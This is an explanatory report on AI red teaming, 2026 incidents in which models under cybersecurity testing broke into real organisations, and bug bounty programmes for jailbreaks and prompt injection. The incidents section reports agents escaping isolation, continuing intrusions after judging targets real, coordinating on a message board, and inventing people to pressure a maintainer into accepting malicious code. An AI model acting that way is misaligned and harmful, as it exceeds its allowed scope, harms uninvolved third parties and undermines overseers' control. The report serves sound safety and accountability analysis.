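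OpenAI's red teamers concede much of this. Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming is no panacea and needs safety thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Cases like the DALL-E flaw, which OpenAI fixed before release, show that red teaming can work. Feffer and colleagues don't deny this, but such cases don't help a reader judge the next announcement. To help readers judge it, a developer could publish the versions tested, the test dates, the areas covered, the testers' backgrounds and the number of serious findings still open.

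*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to question a whole plan. Microsoft partly does this by testing complete products, but a team that spends six weeks attacking the hotel-booking assistant may never ask whether the assistant needs access to the mailbox.

Others object that the company under test has too much control. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring outsiders only partly solves this, because the company still chooses the testers and usually the questions. People who could be harmed,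 such as hotel guests whose bookings might be stolen, have no say in how much risk is acceptable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly objects that OpenAI can approve members of the embedded assessors' teams and gives each group different terms.

Developers argue that they know their models best and have to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. This is a good reason to control who sees a working jailbreak, but not to let the company choose every question the testers investigate. A regulator could appoint the testers and impose the same secrecy rules.

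Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. This limitation matters mostly when testers find nothing. If they get the assistant to forward booking codes, they have proved that it can happen, but if they fail, another team might still succeed.

### Estimating what the testers missed

A developer can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by commissioning two teams to work separately from the same brief. Suppose the first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws.

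The first team found 12 of the second team's 24 flaws, or half. If those 24 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team's 30 are about half the total, so there are about 60 flaws, including about 18 that neither team found. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. With numbers this small, the standard error is about eight flaws, so a true total of 50 or 75 would not be surprising.

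The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. In practice, testers read the same papers, use the same tools and try the same well-known tricks first, so they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same obscure ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws, 40 easy and 60 hard. The first team finds 24 easy flaws and 6 hard ones, and the second finds 18 easy and 6 hard. If chance alone determines the overlap within each group, the teams will have about 11 flaws in common (24 × 18 / 40 plus 6 × 6 / 60). The formula then gives a total of about 63 flaws, with about 21 unfound, when about 57 are actually unfound. A flaw that appears only in Arabic has no effect on the estimate if neither team speaks Arabic.

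The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on jailbreaks and the other on prompt injection, they may find only three of the same flaws, and the formula gives 240. Before comparing the lists, the developer also has to decide what counts as the same flaw, because treating similar reports as separate flaws reduces the overlap.

If the two teams are similar, the developer should treat 18 missed flaws as a rough minimum. It could check the estimate by hiring a third team with different languages and skills. If the estimated total of 60 flaws is right, about 70% of the third team's findings should be among the 42 already known. If most of its findings are new, the first two teams missed many more than 18.

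## When a safety test harms outsiders

Hiring more testers also means running more attacks, and in 2026 some of these attacks hit organisations that had no part in the tests. The tests measured how well AI models can hack. In a typical test, the model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, and must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

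### The incidents

The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For Meta and Google, it relies on press coverage, mainly The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

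| Models | Tester and date | What the agents affected | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, July | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, with credentials and some private data; an application on the cloud platform Modal; OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI security alert, 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July |
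| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | Irregular, from April | Three organisations | Anthropic's review of old transcripts, 23–24 July | Irregular and the victims, 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July); the public, 30 July |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular, date not disclosed | One unnamed company, whose internal systems the model changed | Not disclosed | The public, 5 August |
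| Google: a Gemini model, not the latest | Irregular, May | Three unnamed companies | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | The three companies, date not disclosed; the public, 18 September |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, 25–28 July | An open-source project and its maintainers; AISI found no resulting harm | AISI security alert, 28 July | GitHub and other affected parties, before AISI published its report |

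Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. A team at OpenAI had seen earlier signs in late May, including cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know this, so they had the affected service rebuilt and the tests resumed.

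Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, tests models for several developers. Its test environment was supposed to be offline but was connected to the internet. In Anthropic's most serious case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real domain, and Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

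OpenAI has also blamed Irregular for a separate incident, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public learned of the four developers' cases one by one over seven weeks. Two further cases became public in September. Engadget mentions a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software registry RubyGems, and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth incident at Anthropic.

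AISI ran its challenge 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

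### Configuration errors and model behaviour

Proper isolation would probably have prevented the intrusions in Irregular's tests, since the models used a connection that was already open. It would not have changed AISI's results, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they got past the controls.

The models' behaviour still affected the outcome of Irregular's tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded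 that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the training that is supposed to make a model act as its developer intends. That is a fair description of a model that had been given false information, but less so of Opus 4.7. Google didn't count its own cases as misalignment either, because each time Gemini stopped once it found that the services were real. Stopping was better than continuing, but by then Gemini had already gained unauthorized access to three companies' systems.

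OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The difficulty of the tasks contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the rules. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough to prevent it.

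### Before the test starts

**Responsibility for the environment.** Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew until July that the machines were online. The developer should have final responsibility, because it chooses to hand over a model with reduced safeguards and can refuse to start the test. The contract should name one person at each company who approves the network settings. After Meta's incident, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company who may approve running a model that refuses fewer hacking requests.

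Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. Written limits for the invented hotel-booking assistant might list three mock hotel sites and a test mailbox by address, and would forbid everything else, including contacting real people, opening accounts and publishing software.

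The agents should get this list too, but the network has to enforce it. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that its task did not cover Hugging Face and paused, but it continued when another agent posted "GO".

Before each run, the tester should try to reach an outside address from every machine, look up every fictional name and confirm that the task has a solution. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its staff normally check whether an invented name belongs to a real company, but missed this one. A name that is free in March may be taken by June, so checking once at the design stage isn't enough.

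Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for testing the connection. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, so someone reading 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A simple connection test could have revealed the open connection whether or not a model had used it. But Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, partly blamed time pressure for the error. A developer could write the contract so that the testing period begins only after both companies have signed off on the checks.

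### During and after the test

Irregular argues that monitoring is hard because its models are supposed to carry out attacks, so ordinary security software raises alarms about legitimate work. That is true inside the simulated network, but in a closed test any traffic to an outside address is an error, however harmless it looks, and software can block it without judging its purpose.

When the test needs some internet access, the monitor has to interpret the agent's actions. OpenAI already had software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident.

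An alert also has to reach someone with the authority to stop the run. AISI's staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

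The tester should tell victims as soon as it knows who they are. Anthropic had identified its three incidents by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so they would have had no reason to change the stolen credentials over the weekend.

Google decided that its cases did not need to be disclosed publicly because they had caused no harm. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the victims' names private, but other testers can learn from what caused the incidents. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had published, and found incidents going back to April. If Google had found and published its May cases promptly, Anthropic might have started its review two months sooner.

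A contract can settle whether the developer or the contractor pays for the damage, but it doesn't bind victims who never signed it. It should therefore require insurance and cover the cost of repairs. It should also require both companies to keep the logs and allow the developer to share them with victims and investigators. Irregular itself recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts.

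### What the organisations say they changed

| Organisation | Changes it reports or promises | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated test systems; less internet access; required monitoring of models' reasoning; for the most severe alerts, a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research examined the incident |
| Anthropic | More monitoring of transcripts; better investigation tools; stricter checks on contractors | METR review planned |
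| Irregular | More manual review; an internal team to challenge its assumptions; repeated checks of names; clearer records of each set-up | None announced |
| AISI | Finer network controls; internet access only with a specific justification; live monitoring; checks that tasks have a solution | METR review planned |

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and changed its organisation. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process but has given few details.

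The outside reviews examine the incidents, and nobody appears to have published a test of the new controls. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and the repairs in August. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published a review of the Anthropic or AISI incidents. Its proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitoring could eventually help.

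Irregular's account is the hardest to check. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The account gives no total number of incidents and does not name anyone responsible for the improvements. It traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In November, Lahav told Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that Irregular had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, since the first incidents were in April.

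### Inquiries and lawsuits

In her letter, Blunt Rochester asked Meta to provide a time-stamped account of its incident, full transcripts, and the names of any federal agencies it had told by 7 September. No answer seems to be public. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

The advocacy group LASST has sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST says it had to spend staff time and money on the incident, which it argues gives it the right to sue. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. There was no sign of a ruling or settlement in any of these matters by early December, so it remains unclear how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and its contractor.

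### How realistic a test should be

Real attackers use the internet, so Irregular argues that a simulation without it is less faithful. AISI's test supports this to some extent, because it showed agents aiming social engineering (attempts to trick or pressure people) at real targets. AISI had never seen this before, and a closed test might have missed it. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part, and AISI concedes that only human vigilance stopped the attack in several cases.

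Lahav and AISI both still defend controlled internet access, and AISI's new rule that staff must justify it each time seems right. Many tests could run without internet access. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools, but a local copy of approved software would serve the same purpose if it had no outside connection. That condition matters because OpenAI's agents got online through an internal service that the company provided for installing software. AISI could also test whether an agent would deceive a maintainer by asking its own staff to play the maintainer.

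A developer can also run tests without safeguards only inside a closed network, and allow more realistic conditions only when the safeguards are on. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This arrangement doesn't cover an attacker who is online and has removed the safeguards, which is close to what AISI wanted to measure. To study that case, testers could have a person approve each new outside address, although the delays would make the agent look slower than it would be in a real attack.

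## Running a bug bounty for model flaws

In a bug bounty, published rules take the place of a red team's contract. The developer has to decide which flaws it will pay for and how much. It then has to check every report, including a growing number written by chatbots.

### Why a jailbreak fits badly

Bug bounties developed around software bugs, which usually behave the same way every time. Suppose a guest changes one digit in a web address and sees a stranger's hotel booking. The company knows who could be harmed, and it can repeat the error in a minute, check whether anyone has reported it before, and fix the code.

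Jailbreaks are harder to handle in a bug bounty, and Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, explains why the company left them out of its own. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so Google finds its impact hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, so it needs rules for when two jailbreaks count as the same one, and it had trouble writing them. Finally, there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

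Duplicate reports of model flaws are hard to identify. Suppose one tester gets forbidden instructions by posing as a novelist, and another gets them by posing as a screenwriter. If the developer pays both, it can expect more reports that change only the role. If it pays only the first, it may be turning away someone who found a different weakness. With ordinary software, a programmer could check whether the same lines of code caused both failures, but a neural network has no such lines to inspect.

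The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when someone makes a chatbot swear, but not when someone gets usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because that puts people outside the session at risk. Google accepted that jailbreaks have negative effects and planned to give selected researchers grants to study them.

Prompt injection fits a bounty better, because the attacker harms somebody else. If a web page makes the invented hotel-booking assistant forward a guest's booking codes, the company can see in its logs who was harmed and what they lost. A complete fix is still unlikely, because an assistant that compares hotels has to read pages that strangers wrote. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protections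 instead.

### What AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, taken from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. Ninety-six (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address.

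Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems in their policies. Among companies that build models, nearly half did, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they mentioned. Model extraction means copying a model, for example by sending it many queries.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
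| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on very few policies. The 71% for prompt injection means that ten of fourteen policies mentioned it, in a sample of 264 companies, so it does not show that most AI vendors pay for reports of prompt injection.

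Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy described its effect, such as access to another customer's data. Such effects were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. Someone reporting the hotel flaw should therefore describe the stolen booking codes before mentioning prompt injection.

When vendors explained an exclusion, eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems with reproducing the flaw, and two said they could not patch it.

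A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has no AI rules in its policy but has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues also could not see the rules of private programmes, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025.

**Bias bounties.** Only 5% of the vendors accept reports of discrimination, toxic output or misinformation, although such problems make up a large part of the public incident record. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gives bounty hunters an example query for bias testing. A bias report needs more evidence than most. A tester might have to send the hotel assistant several hundred pairs of requests that differ only in the guest's name, then compare the results. A contest with judges, like Twitter's in 2021, probably suits this work better than paying whoever reports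 first.

### The programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

All three companies now separate ordinary security bugs from at least some model flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that could cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. It pays for prompt injections that take over a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This second condition is close to the old requirement that a programmer can fix the bug.

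A prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for a bounty. This threshold saves staff from chasing flaws they can't reproduce, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a flaw is. The red team's finding described earlier, in which the assistant forwarded booking codes in 6 of 20 attempts, would earn nothing, yet if 1,000 assistants read the thief's page, about 300 guests would lose their codes.

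Chance also affects borderline cases. If OpenAI's staff tried an attack ten times and required five successes, they would reject a flaw with a true success rate of 50% about 38% of the time. A sensible reporter would test the attack many more than ten times before submitting.

OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through separate programmes. The first, described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July 2025 with a ten-level challenge for its ChatGPT agent. For the next round, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

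OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five biology questions. One prompt had to work for all five, to test whether the jailbreak was universal, and it had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Starting from a clean chat excludes jailbreaks that work gradually over a long conversation, which a real attacker could use. A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards hold should pay for these jailbreaks too.

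In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. OpenAI updates the model in scope as it releases new ones. On 27 July it removed GPT-5.5, leaving only GPT-5.6.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any round. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had won, or because somebody had and OpenAI wanted to find more flaws. Outsiders can't tell which, so they don't know whether the safeguards are strong or few people tested them. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes without helping an attacker much.

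Anthropic has also raised its maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's safeguard classifiers and reveals detailed information on biological threats. Participants receive the test questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale.

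Anthropic pays for every "novel" jailbreak, so a tester who comes second can still earn something, though the company alone decides what counts as novel. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, only the first winner was sure of a reward. A virologist who expects to spend 100 hours on a $25,000 prize, and thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being first, can expect to earn an average of $25 an hour, which may not be enough to tempt her.

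SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the programme Google launched in October 2025. Google pays most for attacks on its flagship products, including Search and the Gemini apps, and less for the same attack on a minor product. It still excludes jailbreaks because it thinks a bounty is the wrong format for content problems, and it asks users to report these through the product itself. Reports should include the model and context, which would help others reproduce the problem.

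SecurityWeek also lists prompt injection as out of scope, but Google's top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do that. *FLARE-AI*, a study by Longpre and colleagues that covers Google's rules, counts three of its four categories of prompt attack as in scope. Google seems to pay for an attack's effect on the victim, regardless of the technique.

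| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents; leaks of proprietary information; evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | Not in the announcement | By application |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other flaws | $50,000 | Accepted applicants, with a non-disclosure agreement |
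| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Technical vulnerabilities, which have their own programme | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Changes to a victim's account or data; data leaks; theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000 | Public |

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives Google's maximum as $30,000, which presumably includes bonuses.

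Rewards for security bugs can be much higher. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the top reward in its security bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026. That is more than three times its price for a universal biology jailbreak. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans a security sprint with outside researchers. Piao and colleagues had already found a similar pattern elsewhere. Of 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, nine paid more for these flaws than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, but none paid more for them than its top reward for an ordinary bug.

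### What a higher reward buys

The best evidence on reward size comes from Google's security bounty. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July, using data on 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers.

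Wang and colleagues measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. The number of reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good ("high merit") rose by 211% and their average reward by 157%, which gives an elasticity of 1.34. The number of bugs of high or critical severity rose by 55% and their average reward by 230%, which gives an elasticity of 0.24.

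| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 (+37%) | $1,507 → $4,175 (+177%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 (+55%) | $2,292 → $7,558 (+230%) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 (+211%) | $5,064 → $13,017 (+157%) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 bugs, the estimate is 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The intervals are wide because there are so few of these bugs. High-merit reports rose from one or two a month to between four and five, and their true elasticity could easily be below 1.

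Because Google pays the higher rate for every bug, including those it would have received anyway, each extra bug costs more than the average reward. Before the increase, Google paid about $53,000 a month, for 35.4 bugs at an average of $1,507. Afterwards it paid about $202,000 a month. For the additional $148,000, it received about 13 more bugs a month, at roughly $11,500 each.

After rewards increased, about as many new researchers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Experienced participants found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than they had earlier, which suggests that they could already find such bugs and now thought it worth the effort.

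The study can't establish that the higher rewards caused these changes, because Google raised them for everyone at once and left no randomly chosen group on the old rates. Two other Google bounties that kept their published rates saw no significant rise in high-value bugs, which supports a causal effect. But in October 2024 Google also moved its cloud products into a separate bounty, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, though Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still went up.

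They also looked for a sudden jump in July itself, which would be harder to explain by a gradual trend. The evidence of a jump was reasonably strong for Tier 0 bugs (*p* = 0.028), weaker for high-merit bugs (*p* = 0.067) and absent for bugs overall (*p* = 0.27). A jump may be the wrong thing to look for, because a difficult bug can take months to find.

Other explanations are possible. Google's software might have contained more bugs that autumn, or another buyer of bugs might have changed its prices without the researchers noticing. Google's own reviewers award the "high merit" label, and they might have become more generous with it. All six authors list Google Research as an affiliation, and outsiders can't check the data because it is proprietary. The study counts bugs but does not show whether Google's engineers would have found them anyway or whether fewer attacks followed.

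Nobody seems to have done a similar study for model flaws. If ordinary jailbreaks are unlimited, paying more for each would mostly bring in more reports to review. The Google results suggest raising the top rewards and leaving the lowest ones unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar by paying large sums only for universal jailbreaks.

### From report to payment

Triage means checking, deduplicating, grading and routing incoming reports. For example, a student might report that a restaurant's web page makes a hotel-booking assistant send out a guest's booking codes.

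The triager, who may work for the developer or a bounty platform, checks that the report is in scope and then tries to repeat the attack. To do that, she needs to know exactly what the student used. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People can use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the forms they studied have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for these other details.

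Google found that staff sometimes could not reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a video, because closely related models respond differently and a flaw can disappear when the company adjusts a model. Some flaws are also rare. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, a triager who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). She would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and might reasonably decide before then that the report was mistaken. The person who reported the flaw can help by sending full logs and the number of failed attempts, and the developer can help by running the attempts automatically.

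Next, the triager looks for duplicates. Under its security bounty policy dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report that staff can fully reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This penalises researchers who rush out a vague report to be first, but it can also disappoint careful ones. For example, Anthropic is working on a general fix for flaws that let its coding agent, Claude Code, run commands without the user's permission. It warns that until the fix is finished, new reports of flaws it will cover will probably count as duplicates.

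If the student's report is new, the triager grades its severity and sends it to a team that can act on it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so the student doesn't need to know which programme to use. A panel or staff member then sets the payment. Most reports don't reach this stage. In its first year of accepting reports on generative AI, Google received over 140 and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six led a product team to act on the problem, close to the rate in its other bounties.

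The student will want to know how long this takes. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days but sets no deadline for a decision or a fix. Piao and colleagues found commitments about response times in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the others. For a model flaw, the developer could usefully also give dates for its decision on the report and for a temporary block, since the lasting fix may have to wait for the next round of training.

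### Machine-written reports

Chatbots have made it very easy to write a convincing report of a bug that doesn't exist, but a person still has to spend time checking it. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026. Most were false alarms or poor machine-written findings.

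Some software projects stopped paying for bug reports. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, received seven reports in 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability. Computer Weekly reports that he decided to close the bounty to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. According to Computing, the suspension began in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own bounty in April.

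No leading AI developer appears to have paused a bounty in 2026 because it received too many reports. Anthropic opened its previously private security bounty to everyone in May, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026). The program's rules allow staff to close false or purely theoretical reports that came from a scanner or an AI, and require every reporter to validate the vulnerability and supply a working demonstration. A large company can also afford more triagers than a volunteer project.

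A ban on AI would also exclude good reports. AI Directory reports that submissions to HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, rose by 76% in the year to March, while the share of real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25%. If these figures are right, a company that used to get 100 reports, 25 of them real, would now get 176, 44 of them real. It would learn of 19 more vulnerabilities but have to reject 57 more false reports, which is worthwhile only if it can reject them quickly.

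Some bounties for model flaws may cope better with invented reports than software bounties do. A claimed universal jailbreak is easy to test, because staff can run the prompt on the programme's set questions and see whether the model answers. Testers also have to apply to join, which keeps out people who send the same invented report to fifty companies. Open programmes for agents don't have these advantages. Someone could use a chatbot to invent evidence such as a restaurant page, an assistant's replies and stolen codes, and the triager would have to set up a test account to find out whether the attack was real.

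### Secrecy and safe harbour

Google's bounty lets researchers decide whether to publish, as long as they first give the company reasonable notice so it has time to fix the problem. Its slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic's security bounty is a little stricter. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone.

The jailbreak bounties restrict disclosure far more. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

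Some secrecy about working jailbreaks is justified, but a universal jailbreak for one model may also work on others. A tester who found one through Anthropic's programme would apparently need the company's consent before warning Google. Anthropic's security bounty handles this better because it expressly allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. The model safety bounty could make the same exception for confidential reports to other developers, and let testers publish a general description of a flaw once the company has fixed it.

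Researchers also risk a lawsuit or a ban, because finding a flaw often means breaking a product's terms of use. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of policies that mention AI, but in only 18% of the others. Anthropic's security policy promises no legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The promise has limits that a tester should know about:

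- **Anthropic decides who qualifies.** It judges good faith "in our sole determination", much as Netscape reserved the right to decide which bugs were severe in 1995.
- **It covers legal action only.** The safe harbour clause does not mention suspending accounts, which may worry a researcher more if her work depends on the model.
- **Jailbreaks are in doubt.** The policy invites people to email jailbreaks to Anthropic but puts them outside the bounty, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who tested them on an ordinary account.

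A developer cannot promise researchers protection from legal action by third parties. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that own those tools. A student who plants instructions on a real restaurant's site could face legal action from the restaurant, even if OpenAI welcomes her report. It would be safer for her to use her own page and a test account.

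Some evidence is illegal to possess. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, saving one to attach to a report may be a crime, whatever the developer has promised. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied, only the AI Incident Database, a public register, gave guidance about this on its form.

### Sending one report to several developers

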